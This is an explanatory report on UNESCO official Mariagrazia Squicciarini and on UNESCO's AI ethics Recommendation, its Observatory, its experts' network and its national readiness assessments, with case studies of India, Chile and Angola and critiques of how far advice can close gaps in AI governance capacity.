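# Mariagrazia Squicciarini on UNESCO's AI Ethics Observatory and Experts Without Borders

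## Who is Mariagrazia Squicciarini, and what is UNESCO asking countries to do?

Mariagrazia Squicciarini is an economist and a senior official at UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization. She works in its Social and Human Sciences Sector, which is responsible for UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) ("the Recommendation"). The Recommendation is a voluntary global standard for how governments should oversee AI to protect human rights, human dignity and the environment.

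To follow the Recommendation, a state needs governance capacity, meaning the laws, institutions, staff, skills and money to make rules for AI and enforce them. This capacity varies widely between countries. UNESCO runs two initiatives to help, and Squicciarini has promoted both. The Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory (the Observatory) is a public platform for country assessments, research and examples of practice. AI Ethics Experts Without Borders (the experts' network) is a pool of specialists who help UNESCO's Member States implement the Recommendation.

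### From the OECD to UNESCO

Squicciarini earned a doctorate in economics at the University of Essex. She worked there, at the VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland and at a European Commission research institute in Spain. She then spent more than ten years at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics and advises on policy.

In 2021, Squicciarini was a Senior Economist and Head of Unit in the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, according to her speaker biography for the OECD's *International conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*. She worked on productivity, intellectual property, global value chains, AI, jobs and skills, and the digital gender divide. She was responsible for a working party that develops indicators of industry performance, oversaw a laboratory for detailed economic data, and chaired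 a task force on intellectual property statistics. Most of this work was measurement, which is also a large part of what UNESCO now offers governments on AI.

The AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Mariagrazia Squicciarini*, a profile for a September 2024 conference, lists her as Chief of Executive Office and "Director a.i." (*ad interim*, or acting) in UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector. The Green Transition Forum's *Dr. Mariagrazia Squicciarini* (2025) lists her only as Chief of Executive Office, supporting the Assistant Director-General who heads the sector and serving as the sector's contact for the G7 and G20.

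She still had that title in February 2026, when UNESCO and the Indian government launched a study of India's readiness for AI. She moderated a conversation at the launch, according to SUFE's *UNESCO–MeitY Launch India AI Readiness Assessment Report at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). February 2026 is the latest firm date for the post, and it is unconfirmed whether she still holds it in December 2026.

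At the same summit she chaired a panel and introduced herself as a microeconomist, which she explained as "mathematics applied to economics", especially to innovation and new technologies. The quotation comes from a rough transcript in Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026), which shortens her name to "Maria Grazia". She also said that she knew of no study proving that regulation had held back innovation in the pharmaceutical industry, and that moving from principles to practice is often very challenging. The session summary on the same page attributes to her the phrase "false dichotomy" for the supposed conflict between innovation and ethics, but that phrase is not in her opening remarks and may be the summariser's.

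### What the Recommendation contains

In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its Member States, told the Director-General to prepare an international standard on AI ethics. The Conference adopted the standard on 23 November 2021. UNESCO had 193 Member States then and has 194 now, and some accounts of the adoption use the later number.

The drafters declined to give a single definition of AI because they thought any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead, they wrote about systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", and covered every stage from research through sale and use to dismantling. They were writing a year before ChatGPT, and a narrower definition might have become outdated.

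UNESCO built the document in layers. At the top are four values:

- respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity
- a flourishing environment
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Ten principles bring these closer to working rules: proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; public awareness and literacy; and adaptive governance that includes many kinds of participants.

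Under the more specific principles, governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring (rating people on their general conduct) or for mass surveillance. As a rule, humans should not hand life-and-death decisions to a machine. People should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them, and should be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights. Legal responsibility should always be traceable to a person or an existing legal entity, and states should not give AI systems legal personality.

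UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence says that its values and principles can conflict. For instance, explaining an algorithm in full may expose private data or weaken security. The Recommendation calls for weighing such conflicts case by case, and requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

Below the principles come eleven policy areas, which make up most of the text. The table gives one request from each.

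| Policy area | An example of what UNESCO asks of governments |
|---|---|
| Ethical impact assessment | Adopt a procedure, particularly for public authorities, to predict an AI system's consequences and reduce its risks |
| Ethical governance and stewardship | Investigate harms that AI systems cause, and enforce remedies |
| Data policy | Keep checking the quality of training data, and protect personal data |
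| Development and international cooperation | Contribute expertise, funding, data and infrastructure through international organisations, especially for poorer countries |
| Environment and ecosystems | Assess AI's carbon footprint, energy use and demand for raw materials |
| Gender | Set aside public money for schemes that support girls and women |
| Culture | Examine how automated translation and voice assistants affect languages |
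| Education and research | Develop AI ethics curricula for every level of education |
| Communication and information | Invest in media literacy to counter disinformation |
| Economy and labour | Provide retraining for workers at risk, and look into safety nets for those who cannot retrain |
| Health and social well-being | Leave the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to humans |

This is a long list of jobs for a government, and much of it assumes that the necessary offices already exist. For example, a state that buys AI systems for policing, welfare or health care should have suitable supervisory authorities (public bodies that check whether AI systems comply with the rules), such as an independent data protection authority, monitor their effects. Judges should be able to decide cases that involve AI. A country that already has a data protection authority can give it the extra work,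 but other countries first have to write the law, find the money and hire the staff to set one up.

UNESCO was aware of this. The preamble describes low- and middle-income countries as having "their own capacity" but too small a part in the debate on AI ethics, which risks leaving out local knowledge and values. The principle of fairness gives the most technologically advanced countries a "responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced. Another clause asks developers from countries with ethical standards for AI to respect those standards when selling into countries that may have none. However, all of these provisions are requests, including those that would cost rich countries money.

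### What a state has to do, and what it does not

The Recommendation is voluntary, though press reports have sometimes called it binding. In the resolution that opens the document, the General Conference recommends that Member States apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever legislative or other steps suit their constitutions. Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, a UNESCO recommendation is not ratified, and this one provides for no court, fine or inspection.

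The confusion is understandable, because people at UNESCO often describe the document in grand terms. In UN Today's *Building peace in a fragmented world*, Ana Luiza Thompson-Flôres, who directs UNESCO's liaison office in Geneva, calls it the first global "agreement" on the ethics of AI. That is fair in the sense that governments agreed on a text, but the document is not a treaty.

The document's wording can also mislead. Most provisions use "should", but "must" appears occasionally, often beside a mention of human rights or international law. States already have obligations of that kind under treaties they have joined, and the closing paragraphs state that the Recommendation doesn't replace or alter them. So a government doesn't break international law merely by ignoring UNESCO's call for ethical impact assessments. If it uses AI to violate rights it has promised by treaty to protect, it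 breaches that treaty, as it would have without the Recommendation.

UNESCO's Constitution gives Member States two procedural duties, which a government can meet without changing how it handles AI. Article IV requires each state to submit any new recommendation to its competent authorities within a year of the end of the session at which it was adopted. Article VIII requires each state to report to UNESCO on the action it has taken.

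States should also monitor and evaluate their own AI policies "credibly and transparently", according to their specific conditions. UNESCO can only persuade them and offer practical help.

### Paragraph 49 and the promise of help

The promise of help is in paragraph 49, just before the eleven policy areas. There UNESCO recognises that Member States will be at "different stages of readiness" to carry out the Recommendation. It lists scientific, technological, economic, educational, legal, regulatory, infrastructural, societal, cultural and "other dimensions", so readiness covers much more than computing power or technical talent. A country with good engineers could still be unready because it has no relevant law, or nobody to apply the law it has.

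UNESCO then commits to developing a method that governments can use to assess their readiness. It also commits to ensuring support through guidelines, analysis, the sharing of good practice, and a method for ethical impact assessment, which examines the likely effects of a particular AI system on people and their rights.

Several details of the wording shaped what came later. The offer is to "interested" Member States, so a government has to want an assessment. The text calls readiness "a dynamic status" and describes identifying where a country is on a continuum at specific moments. That suits a diagnosis a government can repeat better than a pass mark or a league table. Elsewhere UNESCO "can be a partner" to states or "can contribute" to their monitoring, but in paragraph 49 it "will" develop the method and ensure the support. This promise by UNESCO is one of the few plain commitments in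 a voluntary document.

The method became the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which UNESCO uses for its country studies. The two initiatives follow less directly from the text. Under paragraph 131, UNESCO collects and shares research, data and news of progress so that countries can learn from one another, which closely describes the Observatory. An "AI ethics observatory" also appears in paragraph 134, but only among mechanisms that Member States "may wish to consider", along with ethics commissions and regulatory sandboxes (arrangements for testing new rules or products under supervision).

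No clause of the Recommendation specifically calls for the experts' network. The closest is paragraph 58, which encourages a network of independent AI Ethics Officers who would oversee AI within governments, companies and civil society organisations. Members of the experts' network instead help Member States implement the Recommendation, according to IE University's *Theodore Lechterman leads discussion on AI in Scientific Research at UNESCO Global*. This work falls under the general promise of support in paragraph 49.

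### Who did what inside UNESCO

Gabriela Ramos led the Social and Human Sciences Sector when the Member States adopted the Recommendation. World Science Forum's *Ms Gabriela Ramos* (2022) lists her as the sector's Assistant Director-General, with a mandate that included inequality, youth, sport and the ethics of science. She has since left. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos* describes her UNESCO work in the past tense and credits her with spearheading the adoption and leading the spread of readiness assessments to more than 80 countries. Her seniority makes the claim of leadership easy to believe, although speakers' and fellows' biographies tend to be generous.

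Irakli Khodeli leads the Ethics of AI team, which helps countries carry out the Recommendation, according to a speaker page on the event platform Grenadine (2025). From 2015 to 2020 he ran UNESCO's social and human sciences unit in Jakarta, dealing with governments in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Timor-Leste and Brunei. He then returned to headquarters to work on the draft Recommendation.

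Squicciarini's role was coordination and advocacy. Her AI, Data & Analytics Network profile describes her as supervising, coordinating and steering the sector's policy work on AI ethics, youth, sport and anti-doping, and gender. By 2025, the Green Transition Forum described her as leading research and policy work on the ethics of AI and neurotechnology. Neither biography mentions her founding the Observatory or the experts' network, and there is no good reason to credit her with either. She has often explained UNESCO's work to outsiders. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2025, she represented the sector on a panel about international cooperation, alongside Togo's digital minister and officials from the UN, the OECD and the Japanese government (IGF, *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact*, 2025).

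The leadership above her has changed since then. UNESCO has a new Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, who has begun an internal reform. MEXT's *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), an organisation chart from Japan's education ministry, shows the top post in Social and Human Sciences as vacant in April 2026. It lists Lidia Arthur Brito, the head of another sector, in brackets, presumably because she was standing in. *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (杨, 2026) reports that Åsa Regnér, a Deputy Director-General, told delegates at the opening of the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI that September that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI.

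## Why does Squicciarini say some countries are less able to govern AI?

Across her public statements, Squicciarini says roughly that a few countries and companies develop most AI, that companies have policed themselves badly, and that governments long had no common standard and now need help applying the one they have. The fullest version is in a set of slides from 2022. An interview, a conference transcript and another participant's account of a roundtable add to it.

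### The argument in 2022

On 25 May 2022, six months after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, Squicciarini presented *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2022) to a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee writes technical standards for information technology.

Squicciarini began with who makes AI. Under a heading that puts AI "in the hands of few", she wrote that groups in the United States and China account for the large majority of AI patents. Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies can keep their best methods secret. In her next two slides, she reported that AI hiring and private investment were rising, citing her own earlier research with a co-author for the rise in hiring.

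Later figures show that AI investment is concentrated, though she didn't claim this there. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites Stanford University's count of $344.7 billion in private AI investment worldwide in 2025. The United States accounted for $285.9 billion of that, or 83%, and China for $12.4 billion. These figures leave out state spending, so they probably understate China's position.

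Squicciarini wrote that public bodies and companies were leaving more decisions to AI, and that the results were not free from bias. She listed human rights violations, privacy problems, bias and poor inclusion as "downsides of self-regulation", in which companies write and enforce their own rules. The slides include no evidence that self-regulation caused these harms, and a badly run public agency can also produce biased decisions.

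The claim that companies still largely govern themselves has better support. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI found that governance remains largely voluntary and concentrated at the corporate level. UNESCO's remedy is also voluntary, though it applies to states. Self-regulation ends only where a government turns the Recommendation into national law and enforces it.

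Squicciarini next spent two slides on the "lack of a global standard and benchmarks", then introduced the Recommendation as the answer. She acknowledged that principles for AI had existed "for many years", but thought UNESCO had added detail about the actions and regulations that would put them into practice.

She also gave figures on data and people, both of which a government needs to oversee AI. In a 2018 study by North Carolina State University and IBM Watson, only 15% of respondents thought their existing systems could produce clean, trustworthy data. About 300 million fewer women than men used mobile internet, and women held a quarter of technology jobs. Research she co-wrote on American job advertisements found that AI work required cognitive and social skills as well as software skills. None of these findings measures governments' capacity, and American job advertisements are a poor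 guide to what a ministry in a low-income country lacks.

The last two slides before the close, on assisting Member States, list readiness assessments, ethical impact assessments and "building institutional capacity", followed by an "Observatory of Ethical AI" and "AI Experts without borders". So UNESCO already had both initiatives in mind by May 2022, under slightly different names.

Squicciarini showed that few countries produce AI and concluded that states need help to govern it. The argument is missing a step, because she didn't compare governments' capacity to govern AI and said little about why it differs.

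### What Squicciarini added in 2025 and 2026

In an interview in India, published in May 2025 in *UNESCO's Ethical AI Blueprint* (Das, 2025), Squicciarini warned against letting innovation get ahead of the ethical and legal frameworks meant to govern it. She described UNESCO's job as helping countries build policies. "We don't view it as a struggle," she said, calling the work a "two-way dialogue" that helps UNESCO learn "what's effective and where further support is needed".

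On this view, a government without a regulator may still know things UNESCO doesn't, such as which public services already use AI. Das also wrongly calls the Recommendation binding, so the direct quotations are a safer guide to Squicciarini's views than the paraphrases.

Squicciarini told Das that young people with a computer and the right training can already use AI to create solutions to real problems, and that the economic benefits are "a matter of access and skills, not fear". But access is limited in low-income countries, where only about 27% of people use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries, according to UN figures cited by Cai and Guan.

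A month earlier, Squicciarini had chaired a roundtable at the Rotterdam School of Management. Bremmers-Carrasco (2025), a doctoral candidate at VU Amsterdam, wrote an account of it but mostly didn't attribute points to speakers, so any given view may be Squicciarini's, a participant's or Bremmers-Carrasco's own.

The account presents developing countries as active participants in the debate on AI despite their weak infrastructure. To gain real power, they need local expertise and conditions for innovation that fit both local values and global human rights. Neighbouring countries can build capacity through exchanges in UNESCO's regional councils. Bremmers-Carrasco also says that large companies can afford to invest in AI, while small ones struggle to. AI agents might give small firms cheap access to expert knowledge, but they could also displace skilled workers.

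Bremmers-Carrasco ends the account with a comparison to medicines, writing that regulation did not hold back the pharmaceutical industry and gave the public reason to trust that drugs were safe and effective. Squicciarini probably supplied this example, because she made the same point more cautiously on the New Delhi panel in February 2026, saying she knew of no study showing harm. Her not knowing of one is weak evidence, since economists have argued for decades over whether approval rules delay new drugs.

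Tawfik Jelassi, then an Assistant Director-General of UNESCO, put the matter differently from Squicciarini on the same panel. He said he saw a conflict between innovation and regulation, but not between innovation and ethics. According to the transcript in Digital Watch, he said creative people should not have their hands tied. The disagreement matters to a government with little money, which must decide whether a new supervisory authority would attract AI companies or put them off.

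### Gaps in technology and gaps in governance

Squicciarini's 2022 argument moves from who owns AI to who can govern it. But a technology gap, which is a shortage of chips, data centres, electricity, capital or data, is a different problem from a governance gap, which is a shortage of the capacity to govern AI.

Developing countries have far less computing infrastructure than rich ones. The UN's AI Advisory Body reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024 that they hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6% of the American total. Advice cannot supply the missing hardware, and the Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to promise computing power that even rich countries struggle to obtain.

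A country can, to a considerable extent, govern AI well without producing it. As the UN's AI Advisory Body pointed out, not every society needs computer scientists who can build models. But whether a country buys, borrows or builds its AI, it needs people who understand what it can do and where it fails. For example, a government that buys software to detect welfare fraud can require the supplier to explain decisions, keep records and accept an audit. To do that, it needs a competent lawyer and a procurement officer, and advisers can help train both.

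Technical strength doesn't guarantee good governance either. India has 16% of the world's AI talent, according to UNESCO's readiness assessment as reposted by SUFE, but the assessors told it to carry out a comprehensive legal gap analysis.

Governments also cannot wait for the technology gap to close before they write rules, because AI is already in use. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) uses 26 national assessments to examine what readiness means once adoption is under way. At the launch of a joint training programme with UNESCO, a speaker for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, warned that officials without the right skills risk entrenching bias in welfare systems and opacity in criminal justice. Both harms can occur even if a state buys all its AI from abroad.

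However, the two gaps overlap. Cai and Guan give the example of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers usually keep the training data private, so a government can adapt such a model but cannot fully audit it. Running the model still takes specialised chips and a technical team. To test how a chatbot performs in a local language, a supervisory authority needs computing power, data in that language and staff who can interpret the results. Expert advisers can tell the authority what to test, but the tests still need funding.

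Advice can therefore partly close the governance gap while the technology gap persists. It helps more with drafting laws, assigning responsibility and writing contracts than with technical inspection or enforcement against a foreign company that could leave a small market.

### Who takes part in making the rules

Many countries have also had little say in international rules for AI. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

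These numbers are narrow in scope, though people often cite them as proof of exclusion. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's Recommendation and two resolutions that the UN General Assembly passed in 2024. If it had included the Recommendation, which 193 states adopted, far fewer countries would have been party to nothing. UNESCO can fairly claim to have given most of the 118 a place in at least one global agreement on AI ethics. The count also measures membership rather than capacity. A country may be absent because nobody invited it, and signing an agreement doesn't show that a country can carry it out.

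Since 2024, the UN has started a forum on AI governance for all its member states, as well as companies, academics and civil society. The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López told UN News (2026) that it was the UN's first platform for discussing how to govern AI. A panel of 40 experts from every region contributes to the Dialogue and published its first report in July 2026.

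Squicciarini would presumably welcome this, since she said in New Delhi she "can't agree more" with the need for a global, coordinated approach. But Chatham House notes that the Dialogue cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful for aligning other countries' rules. At the Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested that countries agree by 2027 on basics such as shared terms and comparable risk categories.

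According to Cai and Guan, developing countries have the most influence in bodies such as the General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are not binding, and the least where binding decisions are made. These countries also have few technical experts in the organisations that write detailed standards, including ISO, where Squicciarini addressed a committee in 2022.

### Does sharing knowledge leave the concentration of AI untouched?

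Scott Timcke, a researcher at the African think tank Research ICT Africa, thinks talk of shared governance distracts from ownership. Timcke (2024) argues in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"* that the important questions are where data centres are, which laws apply to them and who controls them. Appeals to shared commitments are unlikely to settle these questions. He also criticises the Advisory Body for avoiding the role of capital and for making no concerted effort to direct investment to the Global South. As a result, some regions drive technological change and others "merely grapple with its consequences".

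Timcke was writing about the Advisory Body, but the objection applies at least as strongly to UNESCO, which has less money and power to offer than the whole UN system. Squicciarini opened her 2022 presentation with the problem of concentration, but none of the remedies she ended with would move data centres, patents or investment to other countries.

Squicciarini does not reply to this directly in her recorded statements. She came closest in New Delhi, after Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argued that the most inclusively designed products would also sell best. Squicciarini welcomed the point and said that companies that include more people are not doing them a favour, because the resulting systems are better. If so, companies have a commercial reason to serve poorer countries, but those countries would still be customers for systems the companies own.

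UNESCO's answer is that readiness matters more. The official who led its work on the Recommendation wrote in an opinion article for the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, that the "real question" is whether governments, young people and businesses are ready to guide AI. The Recommendation's request for international funding and infrastructure doesn't answer the objection either, because rich states can refuse it.

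The objection is right about ownership, but a competent government can do more as a customer than the objection implies. Cai and Guan recommend contract terms that prevent a country from becoming locked in to one foreign supplier, and an official who knows to ask for them can reduce dependence even if the country owns no chips. Countries also need money and machines. Cai and Guan call for an international fund for building capacity, and Chatham House suggests that groups of countries pool their computing power.

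### Differences within the Global South

So far "the Global South" has covered countries with very different problems. According to Cai and Guan, more than 95% of people in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia use the internet, compared with about 41% in Nigeria, 35% in Kenya and 32% in Rwanda. Cai and Guan compare countries on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, then sort them into four groups by what each country can do and what its government wants.

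| Group | Examples | Main approach to governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Direct AI towards development goals |
| Rule-balancing | The ASEAN countries of South-East Asia | Adapt outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Seek independence in technology and regulation |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Work through regional and international bodies |

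The groups are broad, and the report is noticeably favorable to China's own initiatives, so its policy advice deserves some caution. But the basic finding is hard to dispute, since India, unlike Fiji, can use the size of its market to influence international rules.

This finding is evidence against giving every country the same help, and Squicciarini's approach fits it fairly well. A two-way dialogue lets a government explain its own needs, and UNESCO assesses readiness country by country. The Rotterdam roundtable's emphasis on local expertise also supports tailoring help to each country. In New Delhi, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, gave a practical reason for this: countries with few resources cannot afford to invest heavily in technology when they are unsure of the return.

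The needs of the smallest states are harder to meet. Cai and Guan find that many small island states and other countries with little capacity depend heavily on regulatory templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. A template saves a small ministry months of drafting, but it may rely on a data protection authority or a specialised court that the country doesn't have. Cai and Guan therefore recommend that such countries introduce rules in phases. Regional cooperation could spread the work, but it also takes staff and money, which are scarcest in the countries that need it most.

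## What does the Observatory collect, and how can a government use it?

In her 2022 slides, Squicciarini listed an "Observatory of Ethical AI" among the ways UNESCO would help governments. It opened under a longer name in February 2024, at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Brdo, Slovenia. Gabriela Ramos presented it with David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI and data science, and Reinhard Scholl of the ITU, according to *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant*, the Slovenian government's account of the day on GOV.SI. Some press reports wrongly place the unveiling at UNESCO's next forum, held in Bangkok in 2025.

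The Turing Institute and the ITU developed the platform with UNESCO, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, supported the work. Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco were the first countries to share their results there, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory*.

### What is on the platform

UNESCO planned to publish every country's readiness assessment results on the Observatory, along with contributions from experts. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) lists the intended users as policymakers, regulators, academics, companies and civil society.

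According to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, the country profiles describe the state of AI in each country. Specialists contribute research, case studies and policy recommendations to the platform's AI Ethics and Governance Lab. UNESCO has also been developing toolkits, including one on AI and nature.

The Observatory also carries global statistics on AI incidents, national AI strategies, private investment and patents. The investment and patent data show who produces AI, which was Squicciarini's starting point in 2022, but they are little help to officials writing rules.

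The country profiles are more useful for that. UNESCO asks every national team about procurement law, so an official whose ministry wants rules for buying AI systems can look up which countries have such rules and contact the offices that wrote them. The official would still have to judge whether a rule from Chile would work with a smaller budget and different courts.

### How a readiness assessment works

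UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) includes a model plan that each country can adapt. A government can request an assessment, or UNESCO's headquarters and regional offices can propose a country. UNESCO then seeks support from senior politicians so that ministries will cooperate. It also sets up a national team, which ideally includes the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, UNESCO staff, academics, civil society and the private sector.

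An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's help. If money is short, one consultant may cover several countries. UNESCO trains the team at a launch event, where the members also agree on a work plan. They can meet again halfway through to deal with missing information, sometimes by asking senior officials to help get data released. At a final workshop, a wider group comments on the draft report and UNESCO introduces its ethical impact assessment. Members of the experts' network can help along the way.

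The questionnaire opens with general questions, such as which ministry is responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system makes decisions about them in public services. The rest covers five areas, which UNESCO calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Examples of what the team has to find out |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Whether the national AI strategy has a budget, and whether anyone has checked that it works |
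| Social and cultural | How the country deals with inclusion, public trust, health, culture and the environment |
| Scientific and educational | How much the country spends on research, and whether its universities teach AI ethics |
| Economic | What share of job advertisements ask for AI skills, and whether companies import their AI services |
| Technological and infrastructural | How many people have electricity and internet access, and how far away the nearest data centre is |

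The Observatory has good reason to ask about so much. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on the capabilities countries need to benefit from AI. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, computing power, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story".

Some indicators are weak, though. UNESCO asks for the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" per head, meaning top competitors on a website for data science contests. That number is a poor guide to whether a regulator can do its job. Figures per head can also make small states look better equipped than they are, since a single data centre on a small island produces a high number. Many figures come from international databases, and if a database leaves a country out, the team can use local figures that may not be fully comparable. Teams can also skip questions,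 as long as they cover every category.

The final report describes where the country stands on each dimension. It comes with a roadmap, which lists the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen and reflects the government's priorities. A government can use this evidence to argue for domestic funding, and UNESCO uses it to decide what help to offer. The government can later ask UNESCO for a new assessment to track its progress.

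The assessment is diagnostic. UNESCO states that the aim is "not to rank countries against each other", but it allows comparisons on specific topics so that countries can learn from one another.

Officials and journalists can still turn a diagnosis into a score. In June 2026 Angola's press agency reported that the country was more than 83% prepared for the ethical use of AI (allAfrica, *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI*, 2026). UNESCO's national consultant, Vicente Lopes, said Angola was effectively prepared on 50.9% of the measure, partially prepared on 32.7% and unprepared on 16%. The 83% adds the first two figures, so a headline calling Angola half prepared would have been just as accurate. A single percentage also hides which gaps matter most. Lacking a data protection authority, for example, is a much bigger problem than having too few AI ethics conferences.

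### An example: India

UNESCO assessed India with the country's IT ministry and a law firm, Ikigai Law, holding five consultations in Delhi, Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Guwahati. More than 200 experts from government, universities and industry attended the last one, on 3 June 2025, according to PIB (2025), the Indian government's press office. UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI* (2026) reports that more than 600 people took part in all, over 18 months. UNESCO and the ministry launched the report on 16 February 2026.

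One gap was in the law. India governs AI through a mix of general laws, industry standards and voluntary guidelines, and the assessors concluded that this framework was still evolving. According to Telecom Live's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness*, the people they consulted supported the government's reliance on broad principles but wanted a clearer review of what the rules leave out and better coordination between the central government and the states. The assessors recommended a full legal gap analysis and closer coordination. Coordination matters because the states run their own police forces and many public hospitals, where officials are likely to use AI.

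The published report came too late to influence India's national guidelines on AI. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) shows that the government already had them the day before the launch. The guidelines recommend an AI Governance Group, a committee of experts and an AI Safety Institute, which could all help with coordination. The consultations may have influenced the guidelines, since officials had heard the criticisms by June 2025.

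The assessors also found that public bodies needed more capacity, and recommended mandatory, routine AI training, according to Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness*. Nine months after the launch, the top civil servant in the state of Rajasthan met a UNESCO delegation to discuss a course on AI ethics for officials. The course is close to what the assessors advised, but it was still a proposal, and IANS's *Rajasthan Chief Secy holds meeting with UNESCO on AI Ethics* (2026) links it to Rajasthan's own AI policy.

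Chile has had longer to act. Its assessors recommended data protection and cybersecurity laws and a specialised body to oversee AI policy, according to the Chilean website Indice Latam. UNESCO (2025) reported in a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development that Chile then passed a cybersecurity law, set up a national agency to enforce it and relaunched its open data portal.

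This is the best match between advice and action in the submission, and the action came after the advice. However, laws like this take a long time to draft and pass, so Chile may have started work on it before the assessment.

### What the assessments found across countries

In the same submission, UNESCO's most consistent finding across several countries was that governments struggled to make policy on AI where the legal rules on sharing and managing data were unclear. Chile's ministries had trouble coordinating on data quality and sharing data securely. The country had no policy on AI and the environment, and little information about how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities.

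In Senegal, farming tools trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas did not work well in rural areas or for speakers of local languages. The UN's scientific panel found a similar problem more widely, with large gaps in how well AI performs in many underrepresented languages.

The other examples are about skills, research spending and infrastructure. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, compared with a global average of about 44%. Indonesia spent only 0.2% of its GDP on research and development, and needed nine million more technology workers by 2030. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns and cities, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.

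These findings are examples, not averages. UNESCO chose them because the Commission had asked about AI in science and innovation, and for most dimensions it used findings from only one country. UNESCO was also working on a broader synthesis of the completed assessments, which should give a better picture.

The findings also include gaps in both governance and technology. Chile's ministries can agree on rules for sharing data without buying chips, but connecting Kenya's villages takes more than new rules.

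### How many countries have taken part

Published counts often combine countries that have just begun an assessment with those that have finished one. GOV.SI reported in February 2024 that about 50 countries were taking part and expected another 150 to join soon, a total that would exceed UNESCO's membership. In its 2025 submission, UNESCO counted over 70 countries and mentioned 28 assessments in Africa, which it had used to advise the African Union on its AI strategy. The highest figure, more than 80, comes from Ramos's undated biography at Oxford.

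While India's assessment was in progress, UNESCO's Eunsong Kim said that only ten countries had completed their reports and 72 assessments were under way, according to The Mainstream's *India Undergoes AI Readiness Review Using UNESCO’s Global Framework*. India and Angola have since finished theirs. New assessments are still starting, including one in Kazakhstan in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

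A finished draft can also take months to be published. Bangladesh had a draft in April 2025, listed in a research library as UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The report came out that November as UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). UNESCO's submission does not include a total for published reports, though other governments can use only those.

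### The limits of assessing and publishing

Governments help carry out their own assessments. Their officials sit on the national team and control much of the information. In India, the ministry that runs the national AI programme worked on the report with UNESCO and the law firm, according to Ikigai Law's *TechTicker Edition 74* (2026). This gives the ministry a reason to soften criticism. During the assessment, an Indian official said that the government wanted light-touch regulation, and the assessors later reported that the people they consulted supported the government's approach. That may accurately reflect what the 600 people thought, but it would be more convincing if the ministry had not been involved.

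But an assessment without the government would probably be worse. Often only the ministries know which AI systems they use, and officials who helped write a roadmap are more likely to follow it. India's assessors criticised the legal framework even though the ministry was involved. UNESCO also arranged for countries to review one another's work at its 2025 forum, which provided some outside check.

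The information also ages quickly. India's assessment took 18 months by UN India's count, or nearly 15 by the ministry's, so some of the evidence was more than a year old at publication. UNESCO launched its method for assessing countries' readiness for AI in December 2022, and AI use has since spread widely. According to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, 53% of the world's population has used generative AI tools.

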